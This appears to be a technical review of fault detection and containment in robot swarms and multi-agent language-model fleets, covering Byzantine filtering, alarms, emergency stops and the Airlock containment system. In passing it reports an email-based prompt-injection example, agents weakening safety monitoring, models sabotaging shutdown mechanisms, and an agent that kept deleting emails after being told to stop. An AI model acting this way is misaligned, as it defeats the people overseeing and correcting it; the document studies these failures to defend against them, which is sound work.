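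Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where the agents talk to each other as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a senior agent oversees others who discuss the problem. (Huang and colleagues' conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, one for each way of creating faults, which doesn't fit the 5.5%.) The ranking of the three structures was the same for both models they used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are long out of date.

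Huang and colleagues' experiments are too limited to establish that hierarchy itself protects a team. They tested only two systems of each type, and in the hierarchical ones several agents attempted the same subtask, so the senior agent could compare their answers. One of the flat teams had only two members, so one faulty agent was half the team. The senior agent was never the faulty one. In one flat team and one chain, corrupting the agent that gave out the work led to worse results than corrupting the agent that carried it out.

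Obvious mistakes did less harm than subtle ones. Syntax errors hurt results less than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three of the systems, raising the share of bad lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved results, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Similarly, in the robot swarm, a robot that failed completely did less damage than one that partly worked.

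Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied a more random fault, in which every agent had some probability of giving a random answer in each round of discussion. They scored a team by its average accuracy across all error rates from 0% to 100%, divided by its accuracy without errors. They then trained a language model to design robust networks and rewrote each agent's prompt to suit its place in the network.

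Teams with more agents and more links generally scored higher, but the extra protection required many more of both. On mathematics problems, the optimised team scored 0.81 with 10 agents and 10 links, and 0.85 with 20 agents and 60 links. In the example Zhou and colleagues show, their method gave every agent the same number of links, whereas a rival method attached many agents to one central member and left others isolated.

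This seems to favour equal, well-connected teams, while Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchy. The conclusions probably differ because the faults did. Random answers rarely agree, so an agent that hears from more colleagues can more easily spot a random one. But colleagues may adopt a subtle, plausible error, and then every extra link gives it another way to spread. Cheating spread between neighbours in this way in Vaid's experiments. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which malicious behaviour spread from agent to agent through conversation and stored memories. In another experiment they cite, an attacker's success in a debate depended mainly on how persuasive it was.

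This is a serious problem for applying the robot methods to software agents that exchange text. In W-MSR, adding links never makes a network less robust, because the filter limits the influence of each link. Without an equally good filter for text, links added to make the network more robust may also help an infection spread.

### Filtering text

Trimming works on numbers because they can be sorted, and a false value that moves the average a long way must be near one end of the sorted list. Sentences have no such order, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* has each agent score its neighbours' answers for correctness, from 0 to 1. The agent then discards up to $F$ of the answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest, and rewrites its answer using the rest.

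It is crucial that the receiver does the scoring. The experimenters compared this method with an earlier one that relied on each sender's stated confidence. Of the seven agents, four ran on a strong model, two ran on a weak one, and one was an adversary that always claimed full confidence. When every agent could hear all the others, the earlier method reduced the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50% on mathematics problems and from 85% to 17% on common-sense questions. With scoring by the receiver, their accuracy fell from 81% to 78% in mathematics and from 83% to 82% on the common-sense questions. The common-sense test had only 30 questions, but a fall to 17% is unlikely to be due to chance.

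The method kept the adversary from doing much damage, although the strong agents would have done about as well by ignoring everybody. The weak agents gained a little. With $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, the method needs $n(1+2T)$ calls to a language model, so seven agents that talk for three rounds need 49 calls instead of seven.

The method's guarantee is also weaker than the one for numbers. Under the stated conditions, every answer that an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent, but a false answer that sounds convincing may also score very well. W-MSR trims both ends of the list, but an agent can hardly discard the best-looking answers as well as the worst. The method also assumes that each question has one correct answer, as in the tests, but much of what agents tell each other, such as a plan or an opinion of a supplier, has no single correct answer.

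Another approach is to have agents check the messages, which Huang and colleagues tried in two ways. In the first, which they call the Challenger, they told every agent to question the messages it receives. In the second, the Inspector, an extra agent reads all messages and corrects them. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that a chain of three agents solved.

| Fault in the coding agent | No checks | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
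|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes inserted into its messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The checks recovered nearly all of the loss, which suggests that the other agents could have spotted many of the mistakes but weren't looking for them. However, programming suits this kind of check, because the message itself contains the evidence. An inspector that reads "Expected demand is 105K units" can't check the number without opening the bar chart that the forecasting agent took it from.

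Checking a claim at its source in this way is probably the best defence against honest mistakes. It works best if each message links to the original document or database entry and ordinary code compares the claim with the source where it can. Leaving the check to the receiving agent is less reliable. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, agents often had the contrary evidence and never mentioned it. Checking also takes time, and if every agent rechecks everything, the fleet loses much of the benefit of dividing up the work.

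### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Information-flow control limits what a false or malicious message can cause if it gets through. The system labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, depending on its source. Anything an agent produces after reading untrusted data, including its messages to other agents, is also labeled untrusted. Ordinary code then blocks certain actions if they depend on untrusted data.

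Suppose one agent reads customers' emails and another pays refunds. An email might contain instructions to send a refund to a stranger's account. Information-flow control labels data by its source, and the payment tool accepts only account numbers labelled as coming from the company's order records. The email's wording can't change that label, however persuasive it is and however many agents have passed its contents along. This guarantee doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, but it does require correct labels and that every payment go through the tool. A customer who really has changed banks will also have to wait for a person to approve the new account.

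The main practical problem is that the untrusted label spreads. Nobody can reliably tell which texts in a model's input influenced its output, so the system has to assume they all did. If agents share a memory, one untrusted note can soon leave most of the fleet unable to do anything important. Designers can slow the spread by giving the untrusted text to a separate model that has no tools and may return only an answer in a fixed form, such as a date or a choice from a short list. The other agents never read the original text, so any instructions in it can't reach them.

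An answer in the fixed form may still be false. If a trusted forecasting agent misreads its chart and reports "105,000", the number has a valid format and a trusted label. Information-flow control keeps agents from treating text as instructions, but a fleet needs some other protection against wrong facts. Fixed forms also help with this, because the fleet can run several independent estimates of the same number through a filter like W-MSR.

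### When the bad agents are in the majority

All methods that compare agents assume that the bad ones are a limited minority. This assumption is often reasonable for robots with separate sensors and motors, but ten software agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

Suppose ten such agents read the factory's bar chart, and eight of them read 105,000 while two correctly read 10,500. The designer has set $F$ to 2. Each of the eight receives two values below its own, drops them as extreme and stays at 105,000. The filter has removed the correct readings, and the eight agents agree on the wrong value. The token economy would fail in a similar way, because the two agents that were right would run out of tokens.

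The theorem does not cover a group with eight bad members out of ten. $F$ counts bad agents, but in a fleet of copies the number of agents is a poor guide to how many separate mistakes are possible. A cautious designer would count all copies of one model with the same input as a single agent. Then a hundred copies can't withstand even one fault, and withstanding one Byzantine member takes at least four different models or four independent sources of data. Even four may be too few, because different models often give the same wrong answer.

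## Detecting which agent is faulty

Trimming extreme values limits the influence of an agent that reports false values but doesn't identify it, so the agent can remain in the fleet indefinitely. Other techniques require the faulty agents to be identified first. The barrier functions for hostile robots, for example, protect the healthy robots only if the list of hostile ones is correct.

Producing that list takes detection, which establishes that something is wrong, and diagnosis, which identifies the faulty agent and what has failed in it. The Melbourne ground station showed errors soon after take-off, but identifying the wind as the cause took an investigation.

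A robot can look for faults in itself, or its peers can look for them. The robot has better data than its peers because it has access to its own motor commands. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, describes a neural network that Christensen and colleagues trained to detect faults from the signals entering and leaving a robot's controller. It reliably found stuck motors within seconds, except while the robot was waiting and its motors received no commands to move. It also needed examples of each fault in advance. A robot that detects its own fault may also be unable to report it, for instance if its radio has failed. Millard therefore has the robots monitor each other.

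### Missed heartbeats

The simplest way to detect a faulty peer is to expect a regular signal from it and raise an alarm when the signal stops. Christensen and colleagues published a method in 2009 in which robots flash their lights in synchrony, as some fireflies do. A robot that breaks down completely stops flashing, and its neighbours treat it as faulty.

A heartbeat is a signal that an agent sends at regular intervals to show it is still working. The main decision is how many beats in a row may go missing before an alarm goes off. Suppose each of 1,000 agents sends a beat every 5 seconds, and the network loses 1% of beats at random. Setting the alarm to go off after two missed beats would cause about 1,700 false alarms a day. Waiting for a third would reduce that to about 17, but a real failure would then take 10 to 15 seconds to notice. If the network goes down, every agent seems to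 fail at once.

Heartbeats work in almost the same way for software agents as for robots. In both cases, their main weakness is that they detect complete failures but can miss partial ones, which often do more harm. The e-pucks that held back their swarm kept flashing after their motors had failed. The program that runs a software agent can likewise keep sending heartbeats while the agent repeats the same failed command for an hour. Requiring a sign of progress, such as a finished subtask, is safer, but the deadline has to be long because a language model may need many minutes for one step.

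### Comparing a robot with a simulated copy

A partial failure usually shows in how a robot moves. In Millard's method, each robot carries a small simulator and uses it to work out what a neighbour should have done:

1. The observer records its neighbours' positions for five seconds.
2. It places a copy of one neighbour at that neighbour's starting point in the simulator. The copy follows the program that a healthy robot would follow, while the other robots repeat their recorded movements.
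3. It runs the simulation 30 times with different random noise, which gives 30 possible end points.
4. It draws a boundary around the places where end points are likely, and flags the neighbour if its real end point lies outside.

The boundary can enclose several separate regions. For example, if a robot might swerve left or right around an obstacle, its healthy end points form two clusters, and an end point halfway between them would be suspicious even though it is close to the average.

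Millard devised seven failures to test this in simulation, including a wheel that turns at half speed, a blind spot in front of the robot and a controller that switches behaviour at random. Subtle faults are easier to see in a longer recording, because a slightly slow wheel leaves the robot further and further from where it should be. But a real robot drifts away from its simulated copy even without a fault, and every encounter with another robot makes the prediction less certain.

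The method requires every observer to know what program its neighbours run. For software agents, the nearest equivalent is to give an agent's task to fresh copies of it and compare their results with its own. This could expose an agent that an attacker has taken over or whose memory contains a bad note. It would also multiply the computation needed, and it would miss any mistake the copies also make.

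### Comparing a robot with its neighbours

Outlier detection does not need a model of healthy behaviour. It assumes that most robots are healthy and looks for one that behaves differently. Millard gives the example of a robot that collects few objects. It may be faulty, or it may be working in an area where few objects are left. If its neighbours are collecting just as few, the area is the more likely explanation.

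O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, builds on this idea with a model inspired by the immune system. Each robot cuts its recent behaviour into five-second snippets, which play the part of antibodies. For the motors, a snippet records speed, turning rate and power use. Every snippet has a score $x$, which changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}=m_{\text{self}}\,(1+k_1\,m_{\text{fault}})-k_2\sum_j m_j-k_3.$$

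Here $m_{\text{self}}$ measures how well the snippet matches the robot's own last 50 seconds, $m_{\text{fault}}$ is its best match with a stored example of an earlier fault, and $m_j$ is its match with the last 50 seconds of neighbour $j$. The constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ set the balance between these matches. The score rises when a robot keeps repeating a behaviour and falls when its neighbours share that behaviour. A score above 1 sets off the alarm.

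O'Keeffe studied robots that wear out gradually, for instance as dust collects in their motors. Each simulated robot had a health value that fell from 1 towards 0, and a swarm that gathered objects did best when robots went for repair at about 0.75. In the main test, one of ten robots wore out while the others stayed above 0.75. The ranges below cover the medians from three versions of the test, which differed in how much the health of the other nine robots varied.

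| Stored examples of faults | Share of faulty time detected: motors | Motor health at the alarm | Share of faulty time detected: sensors | Sensor health at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64–78% | 0.40–0.53 | 79–85% | 0.53–0.61 |
| Found by the model without examples | 79–86% | 0.54–0.60 | 84–86% | 0.55–0.63 |
| Found by the model in the row above | 82–86% | 0.57–0.60 | 93–100% | 0.64–0.74 |

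The median robot spent none of its healthy time under a false alarm. This figure makes the last version of the sensor detector look better than it was. In a further test, that version raised false alarms at a high rate, sometimes at least as often as true ones. The false alarms were mostly brief, so they had little effect on a measure based on time.

The alarms also came later than they should have. The model recalculates its scores only every 50 seconds, and a motor at 0.74 behaves almost exactly like one at 0.76. At a typical rate of wear in these simulations, a motor takes almost four minutes to fall from 0.75 to 0.57. The delay was tolerable here because robots could still drive back to base until their health fell to about 0.3. A follow-up paper, *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025), let every robot in the swarm wear out. The alarms came at a median health of 0.63 for motors and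 0.52 for sensors, usually early enough for the robot to return for repair. Motor detection was reliable only when at least five robots were moving.

The 2024 model also tries to diagnose the fault. It keeps separate snippets for motors and sensors, so a correct alarm also shows which of the two has failed. To tell whether the left motor, the right motor or both are worn, it looks up the stored fault that matches best. This was correct in 79% of cases. However, both motors were worn in 75% of all detections, so a program that always output "both" would have done nearly as well.

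### Faults that come and go, and faults that everyone shares

An intermittent fault appears, disappears and returns, such as when a robot briefly loses its satellite signal beside a tall building. Outlier methods average behaviour over time, so they tend to miss such faults. A wheel that stalls for one second in every fifty lowers a robot's average speed by 2%, which is less than the difference of about 7% that could exist between the top speeds of healthy robots in O'Keeffe's simulation. False data may have spread through the swarm before enough stalls accumulate to stand out.

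*Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares messages instead of behaviour. In the simulations, 20 robots fly in formation behind a leader, and each follower steers by position reports from robots closer to the leader. The robots set up backup routes to the leader in advance. If the reports from the normal route differ too much from those on at least half of the backup routes, the follower switches to a backup until the fault clears.

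The method works well only when faults are frequent. When 1% of reports were faulty, it detected 22% of the faults if one sender was at fault and 34% if two were. As faults became common, detection rose to about 90% and false alarms fell from between 21% and 33% to less than 10%. With one faulty sender, rare faults and very little noise, the method flagged 27% of faulty reports and 33% of healthy ones, so a flagged report was slightly more likely to be healthy than an unflagged one.

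A high detection rate didn't keep the formation together either. In a test with 200 robots, Oğuz and colleagues raised the share of faulty reports from 10% to 35% for 20 seconds. They suggest that detection might improve from 60% to 90% in such a burst. Even then, undetected faults would fall only from 4% of all reports (40% of 10%) to 3.5% (10% of 35%). By the end of the burst, about half the robots had strayed too far to recover. Without the detection method, nearly all of them had strayed that far before the burst began.

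Outlier methods also fail when a fault affects the whole swarm, because no robot stands out. When six or more of O'Keeffe's ten robots were wearing out, false alarms increased because the worn robots classified each other as normal and the few healthy ones became the outliers. Backup routes don't help if every route carries the same error, and Oğuz and colleagues leave that case to future work. Among software agents, the same problem arises when eight copies of a model misread a chart and the two correct agents look faulty.

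A fixed threshold can detect a fault even when it affects every robot at once. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, had five simulated robots dig a tunnel and raised an alarm when the median of a robot's last 50 power readings exceeded a threshold. If dust clogs all five robots, all five cross the threshold. However, somebody has to choose the right thresholds. A robot draws more power when it carries soil and when it uses both wheels, so the motors alone needed four separate sets of readings.

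### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if faults are rare. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 agents and 2 of them are faulty. A detector catches 95% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. On average it flags 1.9 faulty agents and 9.98 of the 998 healthy ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{1.9}{1.9+9.98}\approx 16\%.$$

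The same detector would look excellent in a test in which a quarter of the agents were faulty.

| 1,000 agents | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 faulty, one check | 237.5 | 7.5 | 97% |
| 2 faulty, one check | 1.9 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 2 faulty, two independent checks must agree | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |

Automatically shutting down an agent at every alarm would stop about five healthy agents for each faulty one. That is worthwhile only if leaving a faulty agent running does more than about five times as much harm as stopping a healthy one by mistake. This may well be true of agents that can move money or delete data, but it probably isn't true of agents that draft summaries.

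False alarms accumulate with repeated checks. If each check has an independent 1% chance of flagging a healthy agent, 63% of healthy agents will have been flagged at least once after 100 checks. Millard's method checks every five seconds, so it would reach 100 checks in just over eight minutes. If a fleet permanently shut down every flagged agent, it would soon have few left.

The table's last row suggests a better rule, which is to let a single alarm trigger a minor, reversible action, such as a pause, but to require a second kind of evidence before a permanent shutdown. The second check has to be independent of the first, because running the same detector twice on the same message will usually repeat the same mistake.

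People also stop responding to alarms when most of them are false, or can't tell which alarms matter. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, according to Zhan and colleagues, monitoring flagged the agents' activity, but the significance of that activity wasn't apparent and the run continued.

### Alarms on permissions and limits

For software agents, the most dependable alarms are based on simple rules. The runtime beneath Airlock already checks whether each agent stays within its permissions, deadlines and quotas, so it can raise an alarm when one doesn't. In a test with agents that exceeded either their permissions or their allotted time, these alarms caught 35 of 36 faulty runs. A failed hand-off between agents caused the one miss. The median delay was 179 milliseconds for one kind of fault and 199.5 for the other, and the longest was 649. In another test, the faulty agent tried to start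 work outside its scope in all 50 runs, and the alarm went off each time, about seven seconds before the experimenters' scheduled alert.

Like O'Keeffe and Millard's power threshold, such an alarm compares an agent with a fixed limit, so it still works if the whole fleet goes wrong together. It is unlikely to report a breach that didn't happen, because the log records each breach, but a badly chosen limit can make legitimate work look like a fault. How quickly the alarm responds depends on how promptly the logs reach the controller. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents, the central log was typically 30 to 90 seconds behind.

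OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, so a detector has to run where the agents it watches cannot change it.

These alarms are seriously limited because they detect only breaches. An agent that does harm within its permissions doesn't trigger them. The agents in these tests were designed to break a limit, so the detection rate of 35 out of 36 applies only to rule-breaking, which may be a small part of what goes wrong in a fleet.

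### Looking for the odd one out in a conversation

Graph-based detectors try to find agents that misbehave without breaking a rule. They represent a team's conversation as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links. G-Safeguard, from 2025, trains a neural network on labelled examples of attacked and healthy agents, then uses it to classify each agent by what that agent and those linked to it write. GUARDIAN, also from 2025, needs no labels. It learns to compress the graph and reconstruct it round by round, and it flags the agents it reconstructs badly, assuming that abnormal behaviour is harder to reproduce. *From Spark to Fire*, from 2026, checks claims instead of agents and filters out unverified ones at their source.

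These designs share the weaknesses of the robot methods they resemble. Like Christensen's neural network, G-Safeguard learns from known examples, so it may miss a new kind of fault. GUARDIAN is closer to O'Keeffe's outlier model, and may come to classify an error as normal if most of the team repeats it. An attacker can also deliberately write messages that resemble everyone else's, a difficulty that mechanical faults such as a worn motor don't present.

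Their test scores can also overstate how reliable their alarms would be in a large fleet. A test that plants one attacker in a team of four has the base rate in the first row of the table above. If 97% of a detector's alarms are correct in that test, only 16% would be correct in the large fleet. Zhan and colleagues included G-Safeguard's response in their comparison of containment methods, but they gave every method the same correct alert. Their results therefore measure what happens after an alarm, not how often G-Safeguard would have raised one.

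### Tracing a symptom back to its source

The first sign of a fault is often a bad result from an agent that merely passed on another agent's error. Airlock records which agent used which output in a provenance graph, so it can trace a bad result back to every agent that might have caused it. In simulation, the faulty agent ranked first on the resulting list in 37% of cases and in the top three in 97%.

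The record is better at narrowing the search than at identifying the faulty agent. In 36 runs on real machines with a single symptom, the ranking depended only on distance from the symptom. The agent that showed the symptom therefore came first, and the true source always came second, tied with agents further back. To separate the suspects, the system also needs examples of good output. An agent that fed both a bad report and a good one is a less likely source of the error. Robots seldom pose this problem in the same form, because the robot that moves badly is the one with the worn motor.

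### A wrong answer with no sensor to contradict it

A robot's fault usually leaves a physical trace. A clogged motor draws more power and turns more slowly, and both are easy to measure. A language model's fluent wrong answer may take as much time and as many words as a right one, so there is no similar measurement that would reveal the error.

Zhan and colleagues tested agents that prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar in a smart home with real lamps. They corrupted one booking and tried six sets of models, including GPT 6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. In every faulty run, the agent that read the false booking accepted it and planned accordingly. No boundary alarm could have helped, because the agents were permitted to switch on those lamps. The experimenters issued the alert themselves, 20 seconds after the agent read the calendar. The simulated-copy method would presumably have failed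 too, since a fresh copy would have read the same false booking.

Detecting such an error requires information from outside the agent, such as a second record of the bookings or a person who knows the schedule. Past records can also help. If a factory normally orders about 10,000 units, a simple rule can flag any order above 20,000. This rule would have caught the forecasting agent that read 10,500 as 105,000, but it would miss a smaller error, such as reading 10,500 as 11,500.

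## Isolating the faulty agent while healthy work continues

Once an alarm has identified a faulty agent, how much it helps to stop that agent depends on what it leaves behind. A stopped robot is still an obstacle, but it stays in one place and people can see it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve them by hand at least 63 times. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of a junction, where other cars had to swerve around them.

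A stopped software agent doesn't obstruct other agents, but its outputs remain, and other agents may already have read them. In the invented factory case, stopping the forecasting agent would achieve nothing once the purchasing agent had read its demand figure of 105,000 units. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law and engineering deal with stopping machines, adds that a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. A clean stop has to cancel these too.

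### Emergency stops and the harm they can do

Industrial robots have three standard kinds of stop, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes for a robot arm. Each has a rough equivalent in software.

| Stop category | What the robot does | Nearest equivalent for a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once and brakes as hard as it can, perhaps leaving its planned path | Kill the process and revoke its credentials |
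| 1 | Stops under control on its planned path, then loses power | Let the agent finish or reverse its current step, then revoke its credentials |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Pause the agent and leave its permissions in place |

A category 0 stop is for emergencies, such as a fault in the robot's own safety controls. But stopping some machines abruptly is itself dangerous. A humanoid robot must constantly adjust its joints to stay upright, so braking them suddenly makes it fall over, according to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU. ISO, the international standards body, is still drafting safety requirements for self-balancing industrial robots. Perez writes that abruptly halting a chemical plant can release the heat and pressure that the running process controls, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

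A software agent that has charged a customer but hasn't yet recorded the order is in a similar position. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it doesn't define a safe state. For a software agent, somebody has to decide in advance what counts as safe for every job with several steps. A category 1 stop is usually the better choice, unless finishing the step could do more harm than abandoning it.

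### When a software agent does not stop

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how an alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her emails. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200.

A proper cancel command can fail too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports three attempts to interrupt an agent in the middle of a 30-second command. Each time, the program running the agent immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and had its full effect.

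Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined six widely used software frameworks for building agents. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had confirmed a cancellation, typically because a tool was still running in the background. Five of the frameworks can also pause for human approval before an action, but the pause stopped only the branch of the workflow that needed approval. When Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on one framework, all 577 actions due in the same step as the approval went ahead during the pause. This flaw in the pause may seldom matter in everyday use, because models working on realistic customer-service tasks made their changes one at a time.

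Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every outside action before it happens. It refuses all further actions from a run that has been cancelled. SoundGate blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per action, but it can't stop an action that reaches the outside world without going through it.

The person who stops an agent also needs to know what it has already done. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which examined public reports of coding agents that got out of control, recommends that agents show which actions they completed and which they cancelled. Otherwise the person may repeat a payment that went through, or assume that a failed one succeeded.

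A stop shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. Perez cites an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The situations were contrived, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would resist in practice. But a model can act only through the program that runs it, and that program can revoke the model's credentials whatever the model writes. Agents can also be too obedient. In another case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop commands therefore need a signature or some other proof of who sent them.

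### What each response misses or destroys

Successfully stopping a faulty agent does not stop other agents that have already read its output. The detector G-Safeguard responds to an alarm by cutting the faulty agent's outgoing links, which has the same limitation.

Some orchestrators can help a fault spread. In the system that *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes, the orchestrator can't cancel a finished subtask. If it cancels a running subtask, the subtasks that depend on it go ahead as if that subtask had finished, unless the orchestrator also changes the plan.

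Broader responses also stop healthy work, as the smart-home experiment showed. In the factory, stopping the forecasting agent's whole team wouldn't even prevent the bad order if the purchasing agent belonged to another team. Blocking every order and payment would prevent it, but would also keep a maintenance agent from buying a spare part. Stopping everything is the surest way to prevent further harm, but it interrupts all work in progress.

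The factory needs a way to find every agent that has used the wrong number. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the built-in controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols and found that none could do this, so they designed Airlock to do it.

### How Airlock traces a fault

Airlock follows a faulty output through the fleet in four steps:

1. On every host, the program that checks the agents' requests also logs their messages, their use of shared files and their outside actions.
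2. A central controller joins these logs into the provenance graph. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, the controller assumes that it used all of them.
3. When an alert names a faulty output, the controller marks that output as tainted and follows the graph forward. Any task that has used tainted data becomes tainted, and so do its outputs. Later turns of a conversation also become tainted if they share its memory.
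4. The controller tells the programs on the hosts which tasks, messages or permissions to block.

Airlock has two ways of choosing what to block. The default, full quarantine, pauses every tainted task and blocks its outputs and pending actions. In the factory, the purchasing agent would stop working on the order for 105,000 units, and the maintenance agent would continue its work.

The alternative, the optimised cut, lets tainted work continue as long as it can't lead to a protected action. Protected actions are those the operator has said must never depend on tainted data, such as paying a supplier or switching on a machine. The controller looks for the set of switches that separates the tainted work from every protected action with the least disruption to healthy work.

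### Finding the cheapest cut

Suppose the production planner has read the wrong forecast and is about to send instructions to the purchasing and logistics agents. The purchasing agent also tells the logistics agent what to collect. The protected actions are supplier orders and truck bookings, and each switch has a weight equal to the number of healthy tasks it would interrupt.

| Switch | Healthy tasks lost |
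|---|---|
| Hold the planner's message to purchasing | 2 |
| Hold the planner's message to logistics | 3 |
| Pause the planner, which holds both messages | 4 |
| Hold purchasing's messages to logistics | 5 |
| Block purchasing's supplier orders | 6 |
| Block logistics' truck bookings | 1 |

The error can reach a protected action by three routes: through purchasing to an order, through logistics to a booking, or through purchasing and then logistics to a booking. Holding the planner's message to purchasing and blocking truck bookings closes all three routes and interrupts 3 healthy tasks. Pausing the planner would also work but would interrupt 4. The set of blocks that closes every route while interrupting the fewest healthy tasks is called a minimum cut. With this cut, the logistics agent can keep planning from the wrong forecast, but it can't book any trucks.

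A switch is useful only if it works in time. Airlock counts a switch as closing a link only if

$$t_{\text{now}}+\beta+L<d,$$

where $d$ is the earliest time at which something could pass along that link, $L$ is the time a command needs to reach the switch, and $\beta$ is an allowance for planning. By default, $L$ is 0.4 seconds and $\beta$ is 0.05. If the purchasing agent will read the planner's message in 0.3 seconds, holding that message no longer counts, and pausing the planner doesn't count for it either. The cheapest cut is now to block both supplier orders and truck bookings, which costs 7 healthy tasks instead of 3.

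Computers can find a minimum cut very quickly if each switch affects only one agent and that agent's switches nest inside one another. Pausing the planner, for example, includes holding any one of its messages. In Airlock's tests, this calculation took about 0.03 milliseconds. The problem is much harder when switches overlap, for example when revoking a password affects every agent that shares it. Airlock then has to try combinations of switches or use a slower general-purpose solver. Giving every agent its own credentials avoids most of this difficulty.

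The agents keep working while the controller calculates, so its information about the fleet soon goes out of date. Airlock therefore applies a first cut and holds any new output from the work behind that cut. The controller then waits until the hosts have confirmed the switches and sent their logs up to that moment. If the updated graph shows no remaining route to a protected action, the controller looks for a less disruptive cut and lifts the holds it no longer needs. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted protected action can occur after that check, provided that the alert identified the correct source and every action passes through Airlock's programs. In the main tests, the median time from alert to check was 0.18 seconds.

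### What the tests found

In the main comparison, Zhan and colleagues planted a fault in seven workflows, each with seven agents on three sites. They ran each workflow three times with an early alert and three times with a late one, for a total of 42 runs. They used simple scripted programs instead of language models so that every method faced the same situation. A run was clean if no tainted protected action took place after the alert.

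Cancelling only the faulty agent through A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, was clean in 12 of the 42 runs. Cancelling everything was clean in all 42, but preserved none of the healthy work that was at risk. Airlock's full quarantine and optimised cut were also clean in all 42, and preserved medians of 83% and 100% of that work, respectively. LangGraph, a framework that can return a workflow to a saved point and run it again, was clean in all 18 runs that used it. However, it preserved only 16% of the healthy work without redoing it and repeated 25 outside actions, which would be a serious problem if they were payments.

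They then compared several responses on Airlock's own runtime, with 12 more runs in which tainted tasks also took undeclared actions and started new tasks. Blocking the faulty output at its source imitates the method of *From Spark to Fire* (2026).

| Response | Clean runs, out of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output at its source | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's outgoing links | 12 | 100% |
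| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop all tasks downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Hold tainted outputs and actions, but pause nothing | 54 | 94% |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Optimised cut | 54 | 100% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from tracing the fault, since holding everything tainted was already clean in every run and kept 94% of the healthy work. Optimising the minimum cut added less, and a simpler method that picked switches one at a time did as well as the exact calculation. In matched runs, the optimised cut kept 4 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance, and it needed about twice as many control messages.

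The cut kept much more healthy work than full quarantine when the fault spread as fast as the test allowed. In ten runs of one workflow, in which every tainted task could start further tasks, both methods were clean, but full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the cut kept 100%. This gain probably isn't typical, because in 1,860 pairs of simulated runs with spreading faults, the cut was clean slightly more often than quarantine but kept slightly less work. Full quarantine therefore looks like a sensible default for a small fleet, with the cut reserved for agents that are disruptive to pause.

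The trials with real language models were the meeting-room tests from the last section, in which an agent always believed a false calendar booking. Without containment, agents running on Qwen 3.8 carried out 60 wrong actions after the alert, and those on the other models carried out 75 in 20 runs. With either of Airlock's methods, the agents carried out none. When the false booking had reached every room, full quarantine kept the building's assistant from answering any of six questions about the day's schedule. With the optimised cut, the assistant answered five correctly and got the one about the affected room wrong.

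However, letting tainted work continue can cause harm. In the smart-home service with the corrupted lamp schedule, the cut protected the lamp, but the assistant gave users about 33 tainted answers per run after a late alert. Zhan and colleagues had classed answers as unprotected, so the controller did not stop them. In a simulation that counted tainted answers as useful work, the cut allowed 13,556 wrong answers. When the researchers gave tainted answers no value, the cut kept the assistant from reading the bad schedule in all 120 paired runs. A cut chosen to minimize disruption is only as good as the operator's list of what needs protection, and a wrong answer to a manager may do as much harm as a wrong order.

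### Where Airlock's protection ends

Airlock isn't designed to contain agents that try to evade it. Most tests also gave it a correct alert. When the alert identified only an agent that showed a symptom, and Airlock started from that agent, 27 of 36 runs were clean. All nine failures were in a workflow whose original plan was wrong. Airlock contained the branch with the symptom, but other branches were following the same plan.

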